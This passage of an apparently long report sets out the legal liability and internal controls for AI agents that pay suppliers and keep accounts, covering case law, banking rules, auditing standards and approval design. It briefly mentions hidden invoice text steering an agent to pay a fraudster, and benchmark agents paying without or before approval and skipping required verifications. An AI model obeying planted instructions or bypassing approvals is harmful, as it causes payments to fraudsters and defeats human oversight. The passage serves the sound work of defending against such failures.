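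There is less law on software that acts for its user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided in August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on an AI assistant that shops on Amazon through a customer's account. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to have accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant communicated with Amazon only through the user's own machine. By this reasoning, when a manufacturer's agent logs in to a supplier's portal, the manufacturer has accessed the portal.

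The decision concerned only anti-hacking laws and a preliminary injunction, and the court left open whether a more autonomous agent would change the result. According to EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position, the judges also noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. The dispute was still before the trial court in November (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

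### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has had rules for automated dealings for much longer. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Section 14 of the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the purchasing agent mistakenly creates a second order for the last instalment, the supplier's software may accept it and bind the company before anyone notices.

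The company could argue that the order was a mistake and that the supplier knew it. But when software accepts the order, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two programs had traded at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and upheld the trades. The court limited this approach to programs that always give the same output for the same input, and language models generally do not.

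The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person. A company can sometimes escape a deal by showing that its agent exceeded their authority. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). That makes it harder for a company to claim that its software exceeded its authority.

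Even the rules for human agents would often lead to the same result. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a company is bound if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, or if it knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised deal. A manufacturer that discovers an unwanted order for spare parts should therefore cancel it promptly and not start using the parts.

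### When the bank has to refund a payment

Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but not payments the customer authorised by mistake. Under Article 64 of the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. A company that lets an agent send payments with the company's login has probably given that consent, even if a payment breaks its internal approval rules. The bank would therefore not have to refund the €800,000 payment that should have been €400,000.

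In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court similarly held that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction even if a fraudster deceived the customer into giving it.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most transfers between businesses. Section 4A-202 lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's, even if nobody authorised it, when the bank acted in good faith and followed an agreed security procedure that was commercially reasonable. Under section 4A-203, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came from neither a person it had entrusted with payments nor someone who had gained access to its payment systems.

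This test is hard to apply if hidden text in an invoice makes an agent pay a fraudster. The company could argue that it never entrusted the fraudster with anything. The bank could reply that the order came from software the company had chosen to trust, and that planting instructions in that software amounts to gaining access. Either side could win, because the section refers only to persons.

The company usually also bears the loss when a payment goes to a wrong account number. Under Article 88 of the EU directive, a bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the order correctly, although it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the account number matches the recipient's name and warn the payer if it doesn't. Businesses may opt out of this check when they submit payments in batches, which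 is how most companies pay suppliers. A company that has opted out for convenience should reconsider before it lets an agent handle these payments.

### Getting the money back from the recipient

If the bank owes nothing, the company has to seek repayment from whoever received the money. Courts in many countries let a payer recover money paid by mistake, even if the payer was careless. Such a claim works well when an agent pays the same invoice twice, because the supplier had no right to the second payment. It is often useless against a fraudster who has emptied the account, and the company still owes the real supplier.

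The €800,000 payment is a harder case because the supplier was going to receive the extra €400,000 eventually. Citibank made the same kind of mistake in August 2020. It meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million, which repaid the entire loan three years early. Three people had approved the transfer. Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million.

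A trial judge let those lenders keep the money, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the decision in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital* (2022). Under New York law, a creditor can keep a mistaken payment only if the debt was already due and the creditor had no reason to suspect a mistake. By that rule, the manufacturer could probably recover the last instalment if the packaging line has not yet passed its acceptance test.

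German law could lead to the opposite result. Section 813 of the Civil Code prevents a payer from recovering a payment just because it paid a debt early. The manufacturer would have to show that the debt itself, and not just its due date, depended on passing the test. A lawyer drafting the payment clause can make this clear in one sentence.

Under Section 814 of the same code, a payer cannot recover a payment if it knew that it owed nothing. If an agent's log records that an invoice is a duplicate and the agent pays it anyway, the supplier might argue that the company knew. The company would reply that only a person can know something and that nobody had read the log. The courts that attribute a chatbot's words to its operator have not had to decide whether the operator is also treated as knowing what the software has recorded.

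### What the software supplier's contract leaves out

Standard contracts make it difficult for the company to recover the rest from the software supplier. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Limitation of Liability Cap* that Anthropic's commercial terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and limit total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also quotes a warning in the API terms that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". According to Dickinson Wright, the terms of another large provider, which it does not name, make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

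If the manufacturer pays €50,000 a year for its agent and loses €400,000, a cap of this kind leaves at least €350,000 uncovered. To recover even the €50,000, the manufacturer would have to prove that the agent's supplier broke the contract, which is hard when the contract already warns of errors.

These clauses have limits. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts disregard unreasonable exclusions in many standard contracts, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. The Australian firm Astris Law notes in *AI Agent Liability* that the clauses also bind only the supplier and its customer, so they don't protect the manufacturer from claims by anyone else it has harmed.

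A supplier can sometimes be liable to outsiders too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a company that supplied software for screening job applicants. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but the manufacturer cannot claim under it because only natural persons can.

### A wrong figure in the accounts

A bookkeeping mistake can create duties even if no money is missing. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including foreign companies with US-listed shares. Suppose the manufacturer is one of them, and its agent records the first €400,000 instalment as a repair.

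Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material misstatement and its financial statements fairly present the company's position. An executive who did not know about the wrong booking has not given a false certificate on this point.

But they also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated the controls. They must tell the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses. A finance chief who does not know that an agent posts entries without review will find it hard to defend this part of the certificate.

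Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Under the auditing standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement, even if none has occurred. One misbooked instalment may be too small to matter to a large company, but the same agent may code every invoice, and repeated errors could add up to a material misstatement.

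Section 13(b)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act fits agents even more closely. It requires these companies to keep accurate books in reasonable detail and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. A company whose agents skipped approvals as often as those in Bank-World would struggle to claim reasonable assurance, even if most of the amounts were correct.

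The general auditing standards apply when an agent makes an entry, and an auditor would need to be able to trace it back to its evidence. For the misbooked instalment, this would mean seeing

- the invoice and contract, and which of them the agent opened
- the entry in the ledger, with a login that separates the agent from human staff
- the model version and instructions in use on that day, and who could change them
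- the approval, with its time and amount, and what the approver looked at

In a 2013 alert, PCAOB staff warned auditors that a reviewer's sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that the review control worked. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is also weak evidence of why it made an entry, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced the entry.

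Auditors would also have good reason to test an agent more often than ordinary software. PCAOB standards let them rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if the program has not changed, because such a control is not subject to human error. But an agent can treat identical invoices differently, and its vendor may update the model without changing anything in the company's own system.

### A wrong business case

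If the board buys the packaging line based on a bad business case, the company usually bears the loss. Courts rarely hold directors liable for an honest decision that turned out badly, and many Delaware companies' charters protect directors from damages for mere carelessness. Still, directors may have to show that they were entitled to rely on the report they were given.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers or employees. The protection also applies when directors rely in good faith on outside experts, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

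Australian law is stricter for directors. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act 2001, a court presumes that a director reasonably relied on information if it came from certain people, such as an employee whom the director reasonably believed to be reliable and competent. The director must also have acted in good faith and independently assessed the information.

The leading Australian case on directors who relied on others is *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and the auditor, PwC, had not objected. The Federal Court still found that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew enough about the debts to notice the error had they read the accounts carefully. The judge also rejected the excuse that the board papers were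 too long, since a board can control how much information it receives.

No court in Delaware or Australia appears to have decided whether an AI report that nobody reviewed can qualify, but there is a reasonable argument that it can. Delaware's provision covers reports that employees present and does not require them to have written the reports, so a production manager who submits an agent's draft under their own name has presented a report. Directors already rely on figures from spreadsheets and ERP systems without recalculating them. The court decisions that treat AI as a tool also support the argument, because a report made with a tool is still the report of the person who used it.

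The same decisions can support the opposite conclusion. If the agent is only a tool, it is not an officer, an employee or an expert, so a draft that goes straight from the agent to the board does not come from anyone the directors may rely on. Both laws also rest on the assumption that somebody competent has judged the matter. A manager who can't explain the €300,000 in yearly savings has done little more than sign the draft.

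Directors' liability probably depends largely on what they knew. If finance tested the draft and adopted it, the ordinary protection should apply. Directors who know that nobody checked it will struggle to show that they relied on it in good faith. The case is harder when a manager submits the draft unread and the board assumes that someone has checked it. Delaware directors may well be protected, because they relied in good faith on an employee, but Australian directors would still need to have assessed the draft themselves. If it listed the same €60,000 of overtime under both operations and finance, they might be in the same position as Centro's directors.

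### Senior managers in British finance

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the UK are subject to a stricter system, which does not apply to manufacturers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, section 66A or 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the regulators act against that manager personally. The regulators must prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

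In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its IT supplier properly, and that the supplier's assurances that it was ready needed more scrutiny. A manager who accepts a software company's claim that its payment agent is reliable could face similar criticism.

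The law does not specify which steps are reasonable for an AI agent. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on who is accountable when AI causes harm and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they use. Without that guidance, managers may spend too much on checks or avoid useful software, and those who were careless can claim that nobody had explained the standard.

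### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which don't include most back-office work. The classification depends mainly on whether a system affects people in certain ways, such as their jobs or access to credit, and not on how much money it moves.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
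| Matching invoices, paying suppliers or forecasting cash | No | The list does not include these tasks |
| Drafting the business case for the packaging line | No | The decision concerns a machine |
| Assessing a supplier's credit | No for a company, possibly for a sole trader | The credit entry covers only natural persons |
| Detecting financial fraud | Generally no | The credit entry makes an exception for it |
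| Choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss | Yes | The list covers decisions about employment |
| Monitoring and evaluating payables clerks | Yes | The list covers workers' performance and behaviour |
| Assigning invoices to clerks | Only if based on their behaviour or personal traits | Simple rotation is not on the list |

Article 6 exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting job applications by date. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

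The EU has postponed the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell employees before using such a system at work. An agent that only pays invoices would not trigger these duties, but it probably would if the company later used it to rank the payables clerks by how many errors each one makes.

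## Limits on what payment agents may do

Banks and software suppliers rarely cover the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment, so a company depends mostly on its own controls. It probably already has suitable controls for clerks, but some of them stop working when agents do the clerks' jobs.

### Five duties to keep apart

No single person or agent should hold two of the duties in this table.

| Duty | Holder for the packaging line | Risk if the same holder has another duty |
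|---|---|---|
| Creating a supplier | Purchasing agent | With invoice approval, the holder could get a supplier paid that nobody else has ever dealt with |
| Changing bank details | A buyer, after a phone call | With payment release, money could reach a wrong account before anyone else sees the change |
| Approving an invoice | Finance manager, on the finance agent's proposal | With payment release, nobody takes a second look at the amount |
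| Releasing payment | Treasury employee | With reconciliation, the holder checks their own payments |
| Reconciling | Accounting agent | With invoice approval, the holder can explain away a difference they caused |

A company with four people in accounting can't easily fill five roles, even if an agent takes one. If it has to combine duties, it should at least keep payment release separate from the other duties and have someone outside the team look at the bank statement.

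### When two agents count as one

Two agents can have different names and still share a login, an orchestrator or a model.

If the invoice agent and the payment agent use the same login, the ERP system treats them as one user with both sets of permissions. Either agent can then do both jobs, so their duties are separated only in the project plan, and the log can't show which agent did what.

Separate approval and payment agents can still make the same mistake if one orchestrator instructs both. If it wrongly concludes that the last instalment is due, it can ask one agent to approve the invoice and the other to release the money. COSO warns that the rules an orchestrator uses to distribute work can create hidden conflicts between duties. In one of its examples, an AI system sends audit work to a junior employee because someone has mislabelled that employee's expertise. An orchestrator that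 chooses approvers could likewise send a €400,000 request to the person who entered the invoice. The ERP system should choose the approver from a fixed list instead.

Agents that share a model also share its mistakes, so using a second model may help. COSO lists comparing independent models as a validation method. But in Bank-World's credit-facility task, even models from different companies made the same error.

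Separate permissions help even when the agents use the same model, because an agent that lacks permission to release money can't do so even if it misreads the contract. But separate permissions don't make the second agent better at noticing the first one's mistake. For large payments, a person or a fixed rule should therefore handle at least one duty, using evidence the agents did not supply.

### An approval for one exact payment

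In many companies, a manager approves a request and the agent then makes the payment. Nothing forces the payment to match the request. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account. With a purpose and an expiry date added, the last instalment for the packaging line would go through these steps:

1. The finance agent prepares a request that states the payee (the supplier's number in the ERP system), the bank account, the amount of €400,000, the purpose (the third instalment under a named order and invoice) and an expiry time, such as Friday at 5 p.m.
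2. The payment system builds the approval screen from the company's records and attaches the invoice and the signed acceptance certificate. The agent does not write any of the text on this screen.
3. The finance manager compares the documents and approves the request with a login that the agent can't use.
4. The payment system stores the approval and locks all five details.
5. When treasury releases the payment, the system compares it with the approval, detail by detail. If everything matches, the system pays once and marks the approval as used.
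6. If any detail has changed, or the approval has expired, the system refuses to pay and records the attempt. Someone then has to approve the new version from the beginning.

The agent plays no part after the first step, so it doesn't matter whether it remembers the rule or interprets it loosely. An instruction such as "never pay more than the approved amount" is much weaker, because the agent itself has to apply it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, favours, as a general principle, limits enforced by the surrounding system over limits in the agent's instructions, especially for risky actions.

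Since 2019, EU rules have required that the code a customer uses to authorise an online payment work only for a specific amount and payee. But the rules don't cover the purpose of the payment, and they allow an exemption for payment channels that only businesses use. Agents will often pay through such a channel, so a company should ask its bank which checks apply there.

The expiry time matters because the facts can change. In March, a manager may have good reason to approve a payment that would be a mistake in June, after the machine has failed a test. With Tencent's coding agent, IMDA reports, a programmer's approval of a command can remain valid for a whole project, but the software can require a new approval when a later command looks riskier. Mistakes in supplier payments are harder to reverse than mistakes in that setting, so there is little reason to leave a payment approval open at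 all.

The exact amount of some payments is not known in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its own payroll. According to IMDA, the head of human resources authorises each monthly run and caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything beyond it. The account comes from the company, which sells this kind of technology, and includes no test figures. A cap also gives weaker protection than an exact amount. If salaries come to €1 million and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay by €50,000 without exceeding the cap, or pay one employee too much and another too little.

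Citibank's Revlon payment shows the advantage of approving an exact amount. If the approval had specified the $7.8 million that the bank meant to send, the payment system could have blocked anything larger.

### Identities and access

Tied approvals work only if the payment system can identify who is making the request. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which the company can verify cryptographically and link to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. The company should keep these identities in one register and remove those it no longer needs. It should also record in what capacity an agent acted, because a finance agent uses the same login to prepare its nightly payment list and to pay an invoice at the finance manager's request.

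Under the principle of least access, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The finance agent needs to read the order, the contract and the acceptance certificate, and to create payment requests, but it does not need to edit bank details or release money. Access to the bank's website would be especially risky because, as IMDA points out, an agent that operates a browser can do anything a person could do there. A connection that accepts only payment requests would give the agent much less access.

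IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the production manager may order goods for up to €50,000, the purchasing agent should not be able to place a €400,000 order for that manager, even if it sometimes places larger orders for others. The ERP system should enforce this limit, since the agent may not keep track of whom it is working for.

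IMDA acknowledges that most systems for managing access are designed for a single user with fixed permissions, and work poorly when an agent works for several people or starts other agents. For now, a company could prohibit payment agents from passing on their permissions.

Access limits can look correct in the settings and still fail in use. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its agents would reveal information to users who had no right to it. The test covered seven accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts, asked indirect questions about other areas, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. IMDA describes the method but not the results, and the test concerned reading data, not paying suppliers. A company could use a similar method in a test system, giving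 its payment agent tasks that the agent should be unable to complete.

### Changes to bank details

An approval tied to the details of a payment request prevents the account number from being changed afterwards, even if that number is wrong. So someone has to verify the account before anyone approves a payment to it.

When an email announces a change to a supplier's bank account, an employee usually calls a contact already on file to confirm it. This call provides a second channel as long as the phone number doesn't come from that email. The supplier's contact should read out the account details, and the new account stays blocked until they do. Any account change should also void open approvals for that supplier.

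Blocking payments to a changed bank account should not depend on the agent. In Bank-World, three of the four models rarely arranged a verification that their task required. If the ERP system blocks the account automatically and assigns the verification call to a buyer, an agent that skips this step can cause a late payment but not a payment to a stranger.

### Caps and delays

PYMNTS describes spending limits, delegated permissions and instant revocation as essential for agents with financial authority. A cap on single payments is the easiest limit to set, but it misses errors that build up over several payments. For a purchase in instalments, the payment system can apply a cumulative limit:

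Paid so far + new payment ≤ total due so far

A total of €800,000 is due before the packaging line passes its test. If the company has already paid €400,000 and the agent tries to pay another €800,000, the total would reach €1.2 million, so the system blocks the payment. If the agent instead sends two payments of €400,000, the system allows the first and blocks the second. This check works only if someone other than the agent has entered the instalment plan correctly.

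A daily cap limits the damage from an agent that makes the same mistake repeatedly:

Largest loss = daily cap × working days until someone notices

With a cap of €50,000 a day and a weekly reconciliation, the company could lose €250,000. Reconciling every day would reduce that to €50,000. Large payments such as the instalments exceed the cap and should need separate approval.

A delay gives people time to stop a payment only while the money is still in the company's account. Under the EU's payment rules, a company normally can't withdraw an order once the bank has received it. If it schedules the payment for a later day, it can usually withdraw the order until the end of the business day before. Instant payments arrive within ten seconds, so the delay has to come before the order reaches the bank. Switching off an agent should also stop the payments it has already scheduled, since a company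 in a hurry may forget to cancel them.

### Who may change the agent

A company can separate all five payment duties and still let one person change the rules under which agents perform them. Suppose the finance agent clears an invoice if it differs from the order by no more than 2%. For a €400,000 instalment, that allows a difference of up to €8,000. If that person raises the tolerance to 5%, the agent will accept a difference of up to €20,000, and each invoice it clears will still comply with the rules.

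COSO therefore wants companies to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its results. It applies the same rule to prompts and to the documents an agent may search, since changing either can alter decisions as much as changing a tolerance. In its example of an agent that posts reconciliations, several people must approve any change to the posting threshold, the evidence must be recorded, and a sample of results must be checked afterwards. For the packaging line, the accounts payable manager could propose a higher tolerance, but the process owner and someone from accounting would have to agree. The agent should never be able to change its own permissions. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA cites, leaves all permission changes in its own IT department to people, although its agent resolves about 60% of IT requests without an engineer.

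An update from the model's supplier can also change how the agent behaves. In another COSO example, an update to text-recognition software makes a contract tool less accurate, and the company returns to the old version within 24 hours. Companies that rent a model online may not be able to do that. They should at least rerun their test invoices after each update and lower the agent's limits until they have the results.

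Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, propose leaving fewer decisions to the agent. People would set the order of steps, the permissions and the approvals, and a model would do only the work that needs language, such as extracting a payment condition from a contract. No trial supports the proposal, but it suits routine invoices, where the steps rarely vary. It is less flexible, because a person has to deal with any invoice that doesn't fit the planned steps.

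### Records that explain a decision

COSO's list of records includes the prompts, outputs, settings and connected tools, as well as the model version and instructions that an auditor would look for. For payments, the company should also keep the supplier record and contract as they stood on the day of the decision, because a later version may make a wrong decision look right.

The payment system should record approvals and payments, and the agent should not have permission to edit or delete the record. All systems need to use the same clock, or a payment made minutes before its approval, like Gemini's in Bank-World, could look properly approved. The record should also include refused payments, because an agent that keeps trying to exceed its limit probably has a fault, which could go unnoticed because the limit blocks the payments.

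The agent's written reasoning can help find such a fault, but IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent does, even when the model writes it before acting.

How much evidence a company must keep depends on how it uses the agent. When management approves an entry using only the AI's output, COSO calls this reliance and expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. If an employee repeats the match on all or a sample of the items, the company can keep less evidence. COSO also warns against documenting so much that the paperwork cancels out the work AI was supposed to save. A simple test is whether an auditor can explain a payment from its record alone.

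### The controls against known failures

The next table applies tied approvals to errors from Bank-World and the packaging line. Its entries are inferences from how the control works, because Rupawalla did not test agents under tied approvals.

| Failure | Would a tied approval stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without approval or above the approved amount | Yes | A payment cap, in some cases |
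| Payment $20.47 below the approved amount | Yes, until someone approves the new amount | A small tolerance agreed in advance |
| €800,000 instead of €400,000 | Yes, if the manager approved €400,000 | The cumulative limit |
| Payments above the available credit | No, if the approver accepts the agent's figure | A fixed comparison with the available credit |
| Wrong account in the supplier record | No | Confirmation through a second channel |
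| Last instalment before the acceptance test | Only if the system also requires the certificate | A blocker in the ERP system |
| Same fees deducted twice | No | A check of the customer's or supplier's balance after both entries |
| Packaging line with overstated savings | No | A review of the business case before the board decides |

Tying each approval to a specific action would have blocked all 41 actions in Rupawalla's audit that lacked a matching approval. The delay would sometimes have been short. Gemini's early transfer, for example, would have waited four minutes.

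The double deduction is harder to stop because the agent may be allowed to make both entries. A manager could approve each one and still leave the merchant short. A person or a fixed rule has to check the combined effect on the account, so approvals should sometimes cover a whole case instead of each entry separately.

None of the payment controls helps with the overstated savings, because the payment itself is correct.

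### What official and professional guidance asks for

Singapore's framework is the most detailed of the official documents. IMDA published the first version in January 2026 and a revised one in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

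IMDA's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. Elsewhere, it describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it. For a company with 10,000 invoices a month, a threshold is the only practical option, because approving every payment would cause the reviewer fatigue that IMDA warns about.

NIST, the US federal standards institute, has so far mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to define the minimum access an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation in records that nobody can alter. They propose building on existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets one system give another limited access without sharing a password. Their three suggested uses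 are staff efficiency, security and software development, so the first demonstration may not include a payment agent.

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of the comments it received, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as open for comment, with a draft description to come. NIST is also preparing versions of its security controls for single agents and multi-agent systems.

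COSO's guidance is the closest to a finance department's daily work. It focuses on what AI adds to the older rules, such as thresholds and prompts. Its cases are illustrations of the advice rather than trial results.

*COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) presented COSO's guidance to readers of the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine. The institute is one of COSO's five sponsors, so its support for the guidance is not an independent second opinion. The institute's professional standards treat an auditor's objectivity as impaired if the auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An internal auditor who helps to design the payment agent's limits should therefore leave the first audit to someone else.

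| Source | Status | Main demands for a payment agent | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Voluntary | Own identity, least access, human approval at important steps, limits outside the agent, logs | Company case studies; one describes a test of data access |
| Booth and colleagues (NIST) | Draft with open questions | None yet | None yet |
| COSO | Voluntary | Separate configuration from review, several approvals for changes, audit trails, people to handle exceptions | Illustrative examples |
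| Institute of Internal Auditors | Professional standards for auditors | Auditors who did not run or design what they audit | No tests of payment agents |

The documents agree on many points, but they draw on experience with older software and on judgement. None reports how many wrong payments a control prevented or how many correct ones it delayed.

### What the limits cost

Delaying most supplier payments to check them costs little, because the company knows the due dates and the agent can prepare the payments earlier. If a check makes a €400,000 instalment one day late and the supplier charges 10% annual interest, the delay costs about €110. A delay costs more when a supplier stops deliveries or withdraws a discount. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action when no approver is available, so a company needs deputies who can approve payments during holidays.

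Exceptions are more expensive because a clerk has to resolve them. Suppose the controls stop 3% of 10,000 invoices a month, and each of these 300 takes 20 minutes to resolve, or 100 hours in total. If the company has planned for only 80 hours, the clerk resolves 240 invoices and leaves 60 each month. After six months, 360 invoices are waiting, which is about six weeks of work at 80 hours a month. One wrong setting can also create a backlog overnight. In a COSO example, a faulty currency setting causes so many exceptions that the accounting department closes the month's books two days late.

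A department with a queue of stopped invoices will want to raise the tolerances until the queue disappears. Sometimes this is right, because a limit that mostly stops correct invoices is badly set. But the people under pressure to clear the queue should not make that decision alone, and they should first find out how many of the stopped invoices were wrong.

Staff also work around controls that get in their way, often with good intentions, for example by lending a colleague their login before a holiday. Stricter rules may make this worse. According to IMDA, Singapore's government technology agency let its coding agents run some commands in a closed environment without asking each time, and simplified a security set-up that developers found cumbersome. A finance department could similarly drop individual approvals for small invoices from long-standing suppliers and offer an official fast route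 for urgent payments, with a second approver on call. If the fast route soon carries a fifth of all payments, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

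## How much to check, and how to review a report before a decision

Payment controls can stop an agent from paying more than a manager approved, but the company still has to decide which invoices a person should read and how closely to examine a business case. Reviewers have limited time, so the company should use it where it prevents the most loss.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing if it saves more than it costs on average:

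Chance of error × loss × chance that the check catches the error > cost of the check

Suppose 1% of invoices are wrong, a two-minute check catches 60% of the errors, and a reviewer costs €60 an hour. If paying a wrong €200 invoice means losing the whole €200, the check saves an average of 0.01 × €200 × 0.6 = €1.20. The check costs €2, so the company should pay the invoice without checking it.

The same two-minute check on a €400,000 instalment saves an average of €2,400. A four-hour check of the contract and the acceptance certificate costs €240, about €238 more than the two-minute check, but it saves another €1,200 on average if it catches 90% of errors instead of 60%. With these figures, the two-minute check pays for itself on payments of about €333 or more.

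Auditors reason in a similar way. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion.

The loss in the formula is the amount the company fails to recover, which may be much less than the invoice amount. A long-standing supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't. A check can also prevent losses larger than the invoice amount. For example, checking one €200 invoice may reveal that the agent misreads every invoice from that supplier. So a company should check some small invoices even if the amount at stake on each one doesn't justify a check.

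### Why the agent's confidence is a poor guide

The chance of error is the hardest number to find. Agents are often confident when they are wrong, so asking the agent how sure it is and sending only the doubtful invoices to a person can miss errors.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

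| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A company could correct for this if wrong solutions got lower estimates than correct ones. But when the researchers compared a correct solution with a wrong one, the correct one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

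These models are almost a year old and the tasks were hard, but other work also finds overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through long tasks and 65% at the end, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation: the parts of a model that produce its stated confidence respond little to whether the answer is correct.

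*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable to confidence scores. It finds that they can help to rank tasks, but that users should not read them as probabilities before comparing them with results. A company can do this itself. If it checks 200 invoices on which the agent was 99% confident and finds eight errors, the chance of error in that group is about 4%, not 1%. At that rate, a two-minute check on a €200 invoice saves €4.80 on average, which is more than the €2 it costs.

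### What 300 correct invoices prove

To measure the error rate, the company can check a random sample. If a share p of all invoices is wrong, the chance that a sample of n invoices contains no errors is:

Chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent gets 1% of its invoices wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At higher error rates, the chance is even smaller. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 1%.

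If a sample of the agent's work contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug research, where it estimates how common a side effect could be if no patient in a trial had it.

| Invoices checked, all correct | Error rate is probably below | Time at five minutes each |
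|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

Sample size matters far more than the total number of invoices, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for 100,000 invoices as for 10,000. If the sample contains one error, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The result applies only to the agent as it was during that period, so the company has to repeat the check after a model update.

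The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches only 60% of them can rule out only error rates above about 1.7%, instead of 1%. The PCAOB warns that auditors can miss a misstatement in a document they have examined, even when they examine every document. The table therefore allows five minutes per invoice instead of two.

A sample also can't include invoices the agent never entered. To find them, the reviewer has to start from a different list, such as delivery records or suppliers' statements, and look for the matching invoices.

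### Sampling euros instead of invoices

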